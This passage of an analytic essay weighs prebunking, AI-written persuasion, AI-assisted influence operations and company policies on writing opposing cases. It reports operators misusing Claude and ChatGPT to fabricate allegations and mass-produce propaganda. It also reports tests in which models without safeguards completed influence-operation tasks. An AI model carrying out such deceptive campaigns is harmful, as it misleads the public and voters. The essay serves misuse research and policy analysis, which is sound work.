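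If the video caused this result, its effect was remarkably durable. But Instagram did not allow fully random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video could enter the treatment group. People willing to watch half of an advertisement about manipulation may already have been better at recognising it, and that difference would also last five months. The follow-up had 244 respondents in the treatment group and 432 in the control group, and van der Linden and colleagues could not tell whether any of them had answered before.

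The poll was also very simple, with only two answers to choose from, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". In the first poll, only 38% of the control group chose correctly, which is worse than guessing, and even the treatment group scored only 60%. The video had warned about fearmongering, so it may mainly have taught people which label to choose.

Laboratory results apply only to the minority of people who watch the campaign's video. The *Campaign data appendix* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video started playing 472,612 times, but only 49,100 plays, about 10%, reached the halfway point, and 128 reached the end. Advertising cost $8.25 per thousand appearances, or about 15 cents for each half-watched video, which is still cheap.

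### Cheap boosters and tired readers

An AI assistant can write ten boosters almost as easily as one. It could put the health department's answer to the rumour into a text message, a question or a short conversation between two parents. This variety could be more useful than the ease of writing them, since an exact repeat of the video had little effect in the final experiment by Maertens and colleagues. Someone would still have to check every version for errors.

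Boosters also have to reach the people who received the original message. If each person has a one in ten chance of watching enough of the original video, and the same independent chance of watching enough of the booster, only one in a hundred will see enough of both. The real figure should be higher, because some people watch more advertisements than others, but they may not be the people most likely to believe a rumour. A clinic that already sends parents appointment reminders has a better way to reach the same person twice.

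None of these experiments sent people a long series of boosters and measured whether they became bored, annoyed or more suspicious. The two-booster result from 2018 is encouraging, but two messages over several weeks are different from a daily notification. Repeated boosters could also make a rare rumour seem common, and parents might wonder why the county keeps insisting that the vaccine is safe. Viewers learned from PERIL's avatar but trusted it less, which is a reason to measure trust as well as knowledge.

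A cautious plan would be to publish the article with a practice question and send one reminder shortly before the child's vaccination appointment. The reminder should restate the answer in new words, without dramatic warnings. If the department wants to know whether a second reminder helps, it can send one to a randomly chosen half of the parents and compare the two halves' beliefs, trust in the clinic and unsubscribe rates.

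The city's leaflet trial should also leave the same delay between the leaflet and the attack as the city expects in practice. If its reply faded as the climate text did, testing it against an attack after a few days would make it look much stronger than it would be a month later, when the opponents publish their story. Detecting the smaller effect would also take nearly seven times as many residents as detecting the immediate one, before allowing for dropouts. If the city cannot afford that, it would do better to post the leaflet close to the start of the charge and spend the money on a reminder.

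## How the same material could be misused

An AI assistant can write ten versions of the rumour as easily as it can write ten booster messages for the county health department. The department may also have the full case against the vaccine on file from preparing its refutation. Anyone who copied it could immediately post it to a parents' group.

### An argument without its setting

The refutation that follows the rumour in the department's article is important. McGuire's students kept their belief in a truism when a detailed reply followed the attack, but lost some of it when they read the attack alone. The short, exaggerated argument in a prebunking article would make a rather poor attack if someone cut off the reply, but the full-length private case would make a good one.

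A copied argument also reaches people who aren't expecting it. Campaign staff who ask for the best case against their bus lane know that the answer will be one-sided, but a resident who finds the same text on a neighbourhood page does not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives a rough idea of the difference: people who had read a chatbot's instructions to persuade them changed their views only half as much as people who hadn't. A label saying that an AI wrote the text would not restore this protection.

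The staff need to read the case only once, but a dishonest campaign can also publish it under twenty names, so that residents think twenty people reached the same view independently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused the company's Claude models, describes a former editor at a Russian state outlet whose stories reappeared across several channels, each seeming to confirm the others.

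### Strong arguments and invented evidence

Suppose opponents of the congestion charge obtain the city's list of objections and print the story of the hospital cleaner in a leaflet. The story is true, and residents ought to hear it before they decide. The leaflet doesn't mislead anyone, though the city may lose support because of it.

The leaflet would be a fraud if its writers cited the university study of shop sales knowing that the assistant had invented it. Readers can judge whether a flat charge is fair to low-paid workers, but they can't weigh a result that nobody measured. Anthropic's report includes a worse example, which is not an opposing argument in any useful sense. In Malaysia, the operators of a commercial election platform used Claude to help produce intelligence dossiers containing made-up allegations against an opposition politician.

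The vaccine rumour is harder to classify. A full-page case against the combined vaccine could consist almost entirely of true statements about fevers, young immune systems and the number of injections, and still lead parents to a false conclusion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Tong Guo and three colleagues found that about a third of 214,646 fact-checked claims distorted information and that outright fabrication was far less common. A check for invented facts would therefore miss much of what misleads people.

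Whether a one-sided selection of true facts is misuse also depends on whether the question is settled. Such a selection is ordinary advocacy in a debate over a congestion charge, and the city can reply with its own. But the evidence shows that vaccines don't overload a child's immune system, so a selection that hides this deceives parents even if every sentence is accurate.

### The same knowledge in defence and attack

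Guo and colleagues measured how the same knowledge about persuasion affects both readers and people who write falsehoods. They began with claims, about three quarters of them false, that 236 organisations had checked in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%.

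The researchers turned this "playbook" into a briefing for readers. It described the strategies, how common they are and which tend to appear together. The full version added a reminder that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false.

They first tried it on GPT-4o-mini, which played 50 American adults whose profiles came from real survey answers. Each simulated reader rated the believability of 240 false claims, all written by GPT-4o, and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The claims concerned events after the model's training data ended. The table shows discernment, which is the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones.

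| Briefing | Discernment, simulated readers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing improved discernment by 1.29 points, raising the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowering that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. The reminder had a larger effect on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims about which Gemini reported no factual knowledge, the strategies alone halved its discernment, from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower. Adding the reminder raised discernment to 1.96.

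People benefited much less. In the experiment with 749 people, the average gain of 0.23 points was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics participants called unfamiliar and 0.04 for claims on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people cynical.

A lesson in style plausibly helps most when readers lack the facts, but participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. About 15% of people in the two strategy groups dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

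For the attack test, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, with varying amounts of the playbook in its instructions, and 100 simulated readers rated how believable they were. When the readers had no briefing, the average rating rose from 2.68 for claims written without guidance to 2.94 for claims written with the most effective guidance. Adapting the guidance to the topic did not raise it further (2.93).

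When the simulated readers received the full briefing, they rated the most believable set of claims at about 2.36, so the briefing more than offset the attacker's gain of 0.26 points. Because every claim in this test was false, the readers' lower belief doesn't show that they judged claims better.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack only on simulated readers because they judged that a human trial would expose participants to too much deliberately persuasive falsehood. That is a good reason, but it leaves the size of the danger unknown. The defence had a weaker effect on people than on simulated readers. If the attack's effect shrank by the same proportion, the gain would be about 0.05 points, but it could be larger because the proportions may differ.

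The comparison also assumes that every reader has had the briefing. An attacker gains 0.26 points on average by changing one set of instructions. The briefing lowered the rating of the most believable claims by 0.58 points, so a defender would have to reach about 45% of readers (0.26 / 0.58) just to cancel that gain. In the Instagram campaign by van der Linden and colleagues, only about 10% of plays reached the halfway point of the video.

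Even the most believable AI-written claims scored lower than similar fact-checked claims that had circulated, which averaged 3.13. Fact-checkers usually choose claims that have already spread, so these are not typical of what people write. But a propagandist can copy such claims without AI.

Guo and colleagues have restricted access to the labelled claims, the generation prompts and the 2,000 falsehoods. They will judge each request by the applicant's credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse. They plan to publish the 280 claims from the defensive test, the ratings and most of the analysis code.

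The restriction also covers the strategy briefings, since a text that teaches readers to recognise the strategies could teach a writer to use them. Withholding the 2,000 falsehoods does little harm to defenders, but withholding the briefings does more, because a health department that wanted to try them would have to apply for access. Propagandists, meanwhile, already use the individual tactics widely.

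### How well AI-written arguments persuade people

Experiments have shown that AI-written arguments can change political opinions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans, in which GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their politics into the classroom.

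Some participants read a general message, and others read one that the model had adapted to their traits and beliefs. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Each method moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message, although the researchers had expected tailoring to help and conversation to help more.

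Their design could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so it could have missed a 1-point advantage, which would have been a sizeable share of the total effect. Still, the second election trial by Linegar and colleagues also did not find that a chatbot was more effective than an article, this time at correcting rumours.

Newer models appear to be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots from four companies with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges rose by an average of 20.3 percentage points with the chatbots and by 13.5 with a video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from an earlier experiment.

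That earlier experiment, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had found older chatbots no more persuasive than advertisements. Better models may explain the change, but the newer chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 from the older one. A one-minute video can't fit 614 words, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to rely on information, which had made chatbots more persuasive in earlier research, reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

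*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in which persuasiveness rose steadily but modestly with scale. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect.

Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters in experiments across four countries moved by 10 points or more in many cases.

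AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that this also worked when people thought the AI was a human expert. The model in these conversations responds to the particular theory a person believes, and an inoculation message could be tailored in the same way. But these results do not show how well a chatbot could create a false belief.

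### What a persuaded voter costs

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read or talk, whereas a campaign has to find an audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* includes this cost in its estimates:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / share of those people persuaded

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
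|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, using advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, using Meta advertisements and a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, using a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range, $48 to $75, from the journal version of the study. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changes their mind about a policy but may still vote as before.

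The chatbots' advantage over advertisements depends on assumptions about how much of each one's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this for advertisements and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. They assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect, although people who came from Meta advertisements engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did.

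At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The same discount would raise the chatbots' cost to roughly $340 to $530. That discount may be too large for chatbots, since people who choose to talk to one are presumably paying attention. Newer models would also reduce the cost by about a third if their larger immediate effect lasted equally well. The estimates are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper.

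Each conversation with someone recruited through Meta cost $3.68. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of that, and nearly all the rest paid for advertising, so a campaign that got its arguments free would save very little. The supply of willing people is also limited. By the study's estimate, showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them.

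### What influence operations gained

Uplift is what an AI's help adds to what a misuser could already do. Propagandists can do a good deal without AI. The attack messages in the election trials were real articles, and they persuaded people. Propagandists can also copy existing articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns a supposed institute of international experts, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere online. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, but OpenAI's models had not written the website.

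The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, and from Anthropic's report a month earlier. The table compares four of the operations they describe.

| Operation | What the AI did | How the material reached people | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Mostly internal reports, plus some forged documents and audio scripts | Local staff and news outlets | Some false claims drew fact-checks and official denials |
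| Seven fake journalists run from Iran | Edited articles and wrote pitches and comments | About a dozen existing publications, and social media | Nearly 100 articles appeared, but the comments drew little attention |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles | The network's own sites and accounts | Little visible engagement |
| People supplying Russian state media | Drafted, translated and edited news | Established state outlets | From about 2,000 views for one post to a live broadcast |

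The operation with the most AI-written text had almost no audience. Anthropic put the 70 websites in Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. The Russian research centre spread furthest, although its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the centre Category 5, the first time it had rated an operation at that level. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, had produced much of the centre's published research.

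The Iranian operation allows a closer comparison because the same people used ChatGPT for both fake journalists' articles and social media comments. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one publication that accepted the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments, which didn't need an editor's approval, received few likes or replies. OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

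Distribution therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than writing, at least for organisations that can already pay writers. But the evidence is incomplete, because each company sees only what people do with its own models and chooses which cases to publish, and more careful operators may escape detection. Anthropic removed the account behind the 70 websites before the sites had built a real audience. Views and likes are poor measures of belief, and operators may exaggerate their success to their bosses.

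AI can help propagandists even if it only saves them labour. Anthropic says that the people supplying Russian state media produced as much as a trained editorial team normally would. They already had an audience for the extra articles. A group with many followers and few writers probably gains more from AI than a fully staffed state agency or a newcomer with no readers. An anti-vaccine influencer fits that description better than a foreign intelligence service.

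A single opposing argument probably gives little help to someone who wants to misuse it, because models mostly find the common objections, as Kim and colleagues showed. Opponents of a bus lane will already know most of what an assistant can tell the campaign. If the campaign's document leaked, they would learn more from what the campaign had supplied, such as the fact that its journey times came from a survey in the school holidays. The campaign therefore has a reason to keep the document private, but a stronger reason to repeat the survey.

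### The case that volume and tailoring change the picture

Others expect AI to matter much more than these cases suggest. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says propagandists can now work "at a scale that we've never seen before". Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles, according to a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

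If a message changed the minds of 1% of its readers and 10 million people read it, it would persuade 100,000 people, more than enough to decide a close election. But getting that many readers is difficult, and an operation in June 2026 did badly at it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the operation's accounts, probably from China, which posted about subjects such as American data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* described what the operation achieved as "basically nothing".

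The evidence on tailoring is less settled. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, but they acknowledge that other studies have found significant gains from messages a model adapted to the reader. Their model had only the information participants gave at the start of a survey, much less than GoLaxy's system is supposed to collect. But the account of GoLaxy's system comes from a leaked description of what its makers want it to do, and more data about a reader may not make a message more convincing.

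The strongest reason to expect change is that reaching people may become easier. Hundreds of millions of people now bring their questions to AI assistants, so nobody has to pay for an advertisement to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of a widely used assistant could persuade its users on a large scale. Outside text can also get into an assistant's answers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, says language models occasionally link to material from foreign influence operations.

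This makes the low engagement with the 70 fake news sites less reassuring. Anthropic says the sites' articles were meant to improve their search rankings, and a page with few human visitors could still influence the answers people get from a search engine or an assistant. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens or how much it changes beliefs. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but leaves open whether it influences public opinion.

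A large volume of synthetic content could also do harm without persuading anyone of a particular claim. The Soufan Center argues that it can make people stop trusting any source, and that some adversaries want this. A parent who has seen fifty contradictory posts about the measles vaccine might give up on the subject and ignore the health department too. A propagandist who wants to cause this distrust needs a lot of text but hardly needs good arguments, so an assistant that refused to write the strongest case against the vaccine would do little to stop them.

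## When an assistant should supply the opposing case

A health department and someone who wants to frighten parents can both ask an assistant for the full case against the measles vaccine. Their requests may be identical, so companies that build assistants have to decide what a model should write without knowing who is asking.

### What the companies allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly restrict deception and targeting rather than argument. Some of their rules cover how a model should behave, and others cover what customers may use it for, so a request can satisfy one set and break the other.

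The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, lets a model write a persuasive speech for an election candidate (OpenAI, 2025). It forbids political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group, and neither developers nor users can override this. Forbidden examples include a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and a series of posts that uses young Britons' economic worries to stir up anti-government feeling.

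The same document covers people who want to hear their own view attacked. In one example, a 41-year-old father plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind because he wants to "stress test" his beliefs. OpenAI considers it a mistake to refuse. The model should give him the general arguments for the other candidate and neutral information on the issues he mentioned, but it should not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

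OpenAI's usage policies, which apply to customers, are stricter. The Model Spec notes that they ban political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. If a model helped the bus-lane campaign with its leaflet, the model could therefore be following the Model Spec while the campaign was breaking the usage policies.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a newer version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are unchanged, including one against "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Anyone who relies on an example from 2025 should still check that it is in the new text.

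A model is not lying when it argues for a view it does not endorse. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains that Anthropic counts playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion". OpenAI's February 2025 rules, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, required models to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum.

Anthropic has become more permissive about campaigning. Its rules for the 2024 American elections did not let customers use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue (Anthropic, 2024), which would have excluded the bus-lane leaflet. By April 2026, the company was treating requests to create campaign content as legitimate in its tests. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) lists uses that are still banned, including running deceptive political campaigns, creating fake digital content to influence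 political debate and spreading misleading information about how to vote.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices if the purpose is to deceive. It also bans passing off AI-generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. An honest article that refutes a vaccine rumour should comply with these rules, but whether the full case against the vaccine does depends on what the user intends to do with it.

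### How well the models follow the rules

Anthropic measures political even-handedness with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Phan and colleagues had found much lower scores for other companies' models, but they measured framing differently, so the two sets of figures do not show that Claude is fairer.

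In October 2025, OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT acted as if it had political opinions, amplified users' emotional language or covered contested topics from one side, according to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. The report objects that OpenAI never defined "bias". A model could do well on all of these measures and still write a weak case when a user explicitly asked for one side.

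To test refusals, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The legitimate requests are essential because without them, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. But scores this close to perfect suggest that most of the requests were easy to classify. They are therefore little guide to how the models would handle a request for the best case for a false rumour, which could be harmful or legitimate.

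The models did slightly worse in simulated conversations that worked towards an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. These tests did not include the extra monitoring that Anthropic uses on deployed models. The company also tested whether models could run such an operation by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task when training and safeguards were in place. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, so the refusals do not reflect a lack of ability.

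### The case for ready help

A good opposing case might have helped the staff of the city with the congestion charge find the hospital cleaner before their opponents did. The trials of AI-written prebunking did not measure this benefit, because the researchers already knew which attack to prebunk. But the argument for supplying an opposing case does not depend on much evidence, because people find it hard to attack their own work and can't answer an objection that none of them has thought of. Models will miss some unusual objections, which limits the benefit but does not remove it.

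Some people want the opposing case only to understand why their neighbours disagree with them. If an assistant refuses or supplies a caricature, they may conclude that the other side has no case. A full argument might persuade them. In a dispute over a congestion charge, that does no harm, because they asked for a one-sided argument and found it convincing. But a user persuaded that the measles vaccine overloads the immune system has been misled. Wanting to understand opponents is therefore a reason to supply the argument in both cases, with replies when the claim is false.

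Refusals also favour organisations with staff. A national motoring association can pay one researcher to write the case against a bus lane and another to look for weaknesses in that case, while six volunteers who support the lane cannot. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related argument for wide access, opposing AI whose benefits or control belong to only a few people.

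The fairness argument for helping people who are short of staff is convincing in debates where the public benefits from hearing more sides. But it also covers an anti-vaccine influencer with many followers and no writers, and it is a poor reason to help that person spread a false claim more efficiently.

Finally, most people who say that they are preparing a reply are probably telling the truth. That is a reason to help them, but the statement itself is weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows why:

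odds of honesty after the statement = odds before × (share of honest users who make it / share of misusers who make it)

Suppose 19 of every 20 people who ask for the case against the vaccine are honest, so the odds are 19 to 1. If half of the honest users and half of the misusers mention a defensive purpose, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and the odds for a user who mentions one are still 19 to 1. If assistants started to require an explanation, misusers would learn to give one. They could copy the safety explanation from the election-rumour prompt.

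A draft leaflet attached to the request is better evidence of a legitimate purpose, because few people planning misuse would bother to write one. The answer will also deal mainly with that leaflet, which makes it less useful for anything else. But once the leaflet is public, an opponent can attach it too, so it becomes weaker evidence.

### The case for restraint

An assistant cannot check what a user will do with a text. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the model to assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would give someone else the same information.

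Companies therefore rely partly on monitoring. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse, and Google combines automated systems with human review. Monitoring should work better against large numbers of posts than against a single text. An investigator can find a pattern in three hundred posts about one mayor, but a single well-argued page about a vaccine looks the same whoever asked for it.

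It also matters less that an assistant doesn't know the user's purpose when both possible purposes are legitimate. Opponents of the congestion charge have as much right to a good argument against it as the city does. The difference matters only when one of the likely uses would do real harm.

Another worry is that people can separate an argument from its refutation. Replies placed between the objections are harder to remove than a reply at the end, but removing them still takes only a few minutes or a second request to the assistant. OpenAI does not treat a disclaimer as protection. In one of its examples, a terrorist recruitment pamphlet breaks the rules even though the model first says it doesn't endorse the views.

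Replies attached to an attack protect honest readers from being misled by accident. A colleague might open the file without knowing why it exists, or a curious user might otherwise read only the attack. An assistant has good reason to include replies for these people, as long as its makers don't count on the replies to stop a propagandist.

Another argument for restraint is that public messages rarely need the strongest attack. That is a reason to keep the objection in the parents' article short, but it doesn't justify refusing a private request, because the writer still has to know the objection in full. To prepare a reply, the department needs the reasoning and evidence behind the rumour, but not a moving story about a feverish child.

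### Between the full case and a refusal

An assistant can give at least six kinds of answer.

| Response | What an honest user gets | What a misuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | A realistic attack to test a reply against | A finished attack |
| Full case with replies | The attack and draft answers | The same attack, after some cutting |
| Outline of points | The objections and their evidence, in plain notes | A plan that still needs a writer |
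| Weakened dose with refutation | A draft public message | A sentence or two of the rumour |
| Technique lesson | Help with recognising manipulation | Tactics that propagandists already use |
| Refusal | Nothing, unless the assistant suggests an alternative | Nothing |

The outline gets too little attention. It can present each objection in its strongest logical form, along with what is true in it and where it goes wrong, without the prose that would persuade a worried parent. This gives modest protection, because a writer or another model can turn the notes into an article, and no protection if the same assistant agrees to write them up when the user asks again.

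The public article needs a weakened version of the opposing case, but that version is nearly useless for message testing. The worst response would be a deliberately weak case presented as the strongest one. The bus-lane campaign would test its leaflet against that case, decide the leaflet was ready, and end up worse off than if the assistant had refused. If the assistant withholds objections, it should disclose this so that the staff know to look for them elsewhere.

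### Four requests

For a contested policy such as the congestion charge, the assistant should write the full opposing case, cite sources, and flag any uncertain claims. It can add replies if the staff want them. It should do equally good work for the city's opponents.

The staff may also want the case as a night worker would make it. This doesn't violate OpenAI's ban on targeting, because the night worker is the imagined speaker and the readers are the city's own staff. Asking for a leaflet that exploits night workers' fear of losing their jobs to turn them against the mayor would be a different request, even if the leaflet contained many of the same facts.

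How an assistant should respond to a request about the false vaccine claim depends on who will read the text. For the parents' article, it should readily write a weakened version of the claim with a refutation. For the department's private preparation, an outline with replies is usually enough. In the outline, the assistant would acknowledge that some children get a fever and that the schedule includes many injections, and explain why neither fact shows that the vaccine overloads the immune system.

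If the department wants a realistic attack for a trial, it can use an existing one, as Linegar and colleagues did, and ask the assistant to analyse it. The reasoning in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec supports this approach. The spec lets a model translate, summarise or classify much restricted content that a user supplies, on the grounds that people gain little from a new version of something they already have. If nobody has yet written up the rumour, the department would have to work from the outline, and its test would be less realistic.

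The third request comes from a youth worker who wants a pamphlet that would attract teenagers to the terrorist group ISIS, for use in a prevention workshop. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes a request for such a pamphlet, but with no mention of a workshop. OpenAI wants the model to refuse and to explain how these pamphlets use a story of "us against them", a promise of belonging and pressure to act quickly. The model can also list warning signs and give advice on building resistance. This technique lesson gives the youth worker most of what the workshop needs. A new and better pamphlet would add little, and it could do a great deal of harm if a copy got out of the workshop.

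OpenAI also lets a model quote a short piece of extremist propaganda if it labels the quotation and explains why it is harmful. This is close to the weakened dose and refutation used in inoculation. Quoting the same propaganda without criticism breaks the rule. The youth worker should still test the material on a few people first, because one of PERIL's videos taught viewers to recognise a tactic but made the antisemitic claim in the video seem slightly more credible.

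Suppose someone asks for 300 posts against the congestion charge, each in the voice of a different invented resident and adapted to a different neighbourhood. Every argument might be sound, but readers would be wrong about how many people had made them. Anthropic's rule on fake content, OpenAI's on targeting and scale, and Google's on passing off AI text as human work each cover part of this plan. The assistant should refuse and offer to write one leaflet in the group's own name.

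A defensive purpose hardly changes this answer, because a city preparing a reply needs each argument only once. The simulated residents it might use to test messages are different, since the staff know they are invented and read their answers as a forecast. An assistant can supply those answers as survey responses, which nobody would mistake for a neighbour's post.

### Weighing benefit against harm

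These judgements follow a simple expected-value rule. The assistant should help when:

probability of benefit × benefit > probability of misuse × uplift × harm

Uplift here means the share of the harm, from 0 to 1, that would not have happened without the AI's help. The benefit is likewise what the user gains beyond what they could have done alone. Google makes a similar comparison in its exception for harms that public benefits outweigh, but it does not mention probabilities or uplift.

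An AI might be asked for a full-page, persuasive case against the measles vaccine. In this example, the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. Half of the people who ask use the page well, for a benefit of 10 units each. One in ten misuses it as part of an effort that does 1,000 units of harm, and the AI is responsible for 10% of that harm.

Expected benefit = 0.5 × 10 = 5

Expected harm = 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10

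Refusing is better than writing the page, but an outline with replies is better than either. Suppose the outline is worth 9 to an honest user and helps a misuser only a fifth as much as the page would. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and its expected harm is 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, for a net benefit of 2.5. When several forms of help are possible, the assistant should choose the one with the largest net benefit, and refuse only if every option has a negative one.

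The next table applies this to all four requests. For the congestion charge and the recruitment pitch, the full case and the outline use the same numbers as for the vaccine, except that the harm is 20 for the charge and 10,000 for the pitch. The technique lesson has a benefit of 6 and an uplift of 0.001. For the posts, the probability of misuse is 0.9, the probability of benefit is 0.05 and the harm is 100.

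| Request and response | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge, full case | 5.0 | 0.2 | +4.8 |
| Congestion charge, outline | 4.5 | 0.04 | +4.46 |
| Vaccine claim, full case | 5.0 | 10 | −5.0 |
| Vaccine claim, outline with replies | 4.5 | 2 | +2.5 |
| Recruitment pitch, full pitch | 5.0 | 100 | −95.0 |
| Recruitment pitch, outline | 4.5 | 20 | −15.5 |
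| Recruitment pitch, technique lesson | 3.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| 300 posts in invented voices | 0.5 | 9 | −8.5 |

Different numbers could give different answers. For the vaccine, halving the probability of misuse, the uplift or the harm would make the full page exactly as good as a refusal, but still worse than the outline, because its expected benefit is only 0.5 higher than the outline's. If the page's uplift is U and the outline's is always a fifth of that, the page's expected harm is higher by 0.1 × 0.8U × 1,000 = 80U. The page is therefore the best choice only if U is below 0.5 / 80, or about 0.6%. The outline's expected harm is 20U, so it is better than a refusal if U is below 4.5 / 20, or 22.5%.

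With these numbers, people can disagree about uplift by a factor of 30 and still agree on the outline. This is useful because uplift is the hardest input to estimate. The evidence from influence operations suggests that a single argument adds little to what a propagandist can already do, but it is consistent with an uplift of either 0.1% or 5%. Someone confident in the lower figure should write the full page.

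Whether the assistant should write the posts depends less on uplift than on the purpose of the request. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of misuse would have to fall from 90% to below 5% before the assistant should write them. That is hard to imagine, because more than 19 in 20 people who ask for posts from 300 invented neighbours would need to have a harmless use for them.

The rule has a moral weakness: it lets benefits to the people who ask offset harm to parents who never took part in the conversation. Someone who thinks that is unfair can give the harm extra weight, and the assistant would then answer more requests with the outline or a refusal.

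Uplift also depends on what other companies do. Each company can argue that its own uplift is close to zero because a user it refuses will get the same page from a competitor. If they all reason this way, all their assistants will write the page, and no company will consider itself responsible for the result. To avoid this, a company should estimate what a misuser would gain if every comparable assistant followed the same rule.
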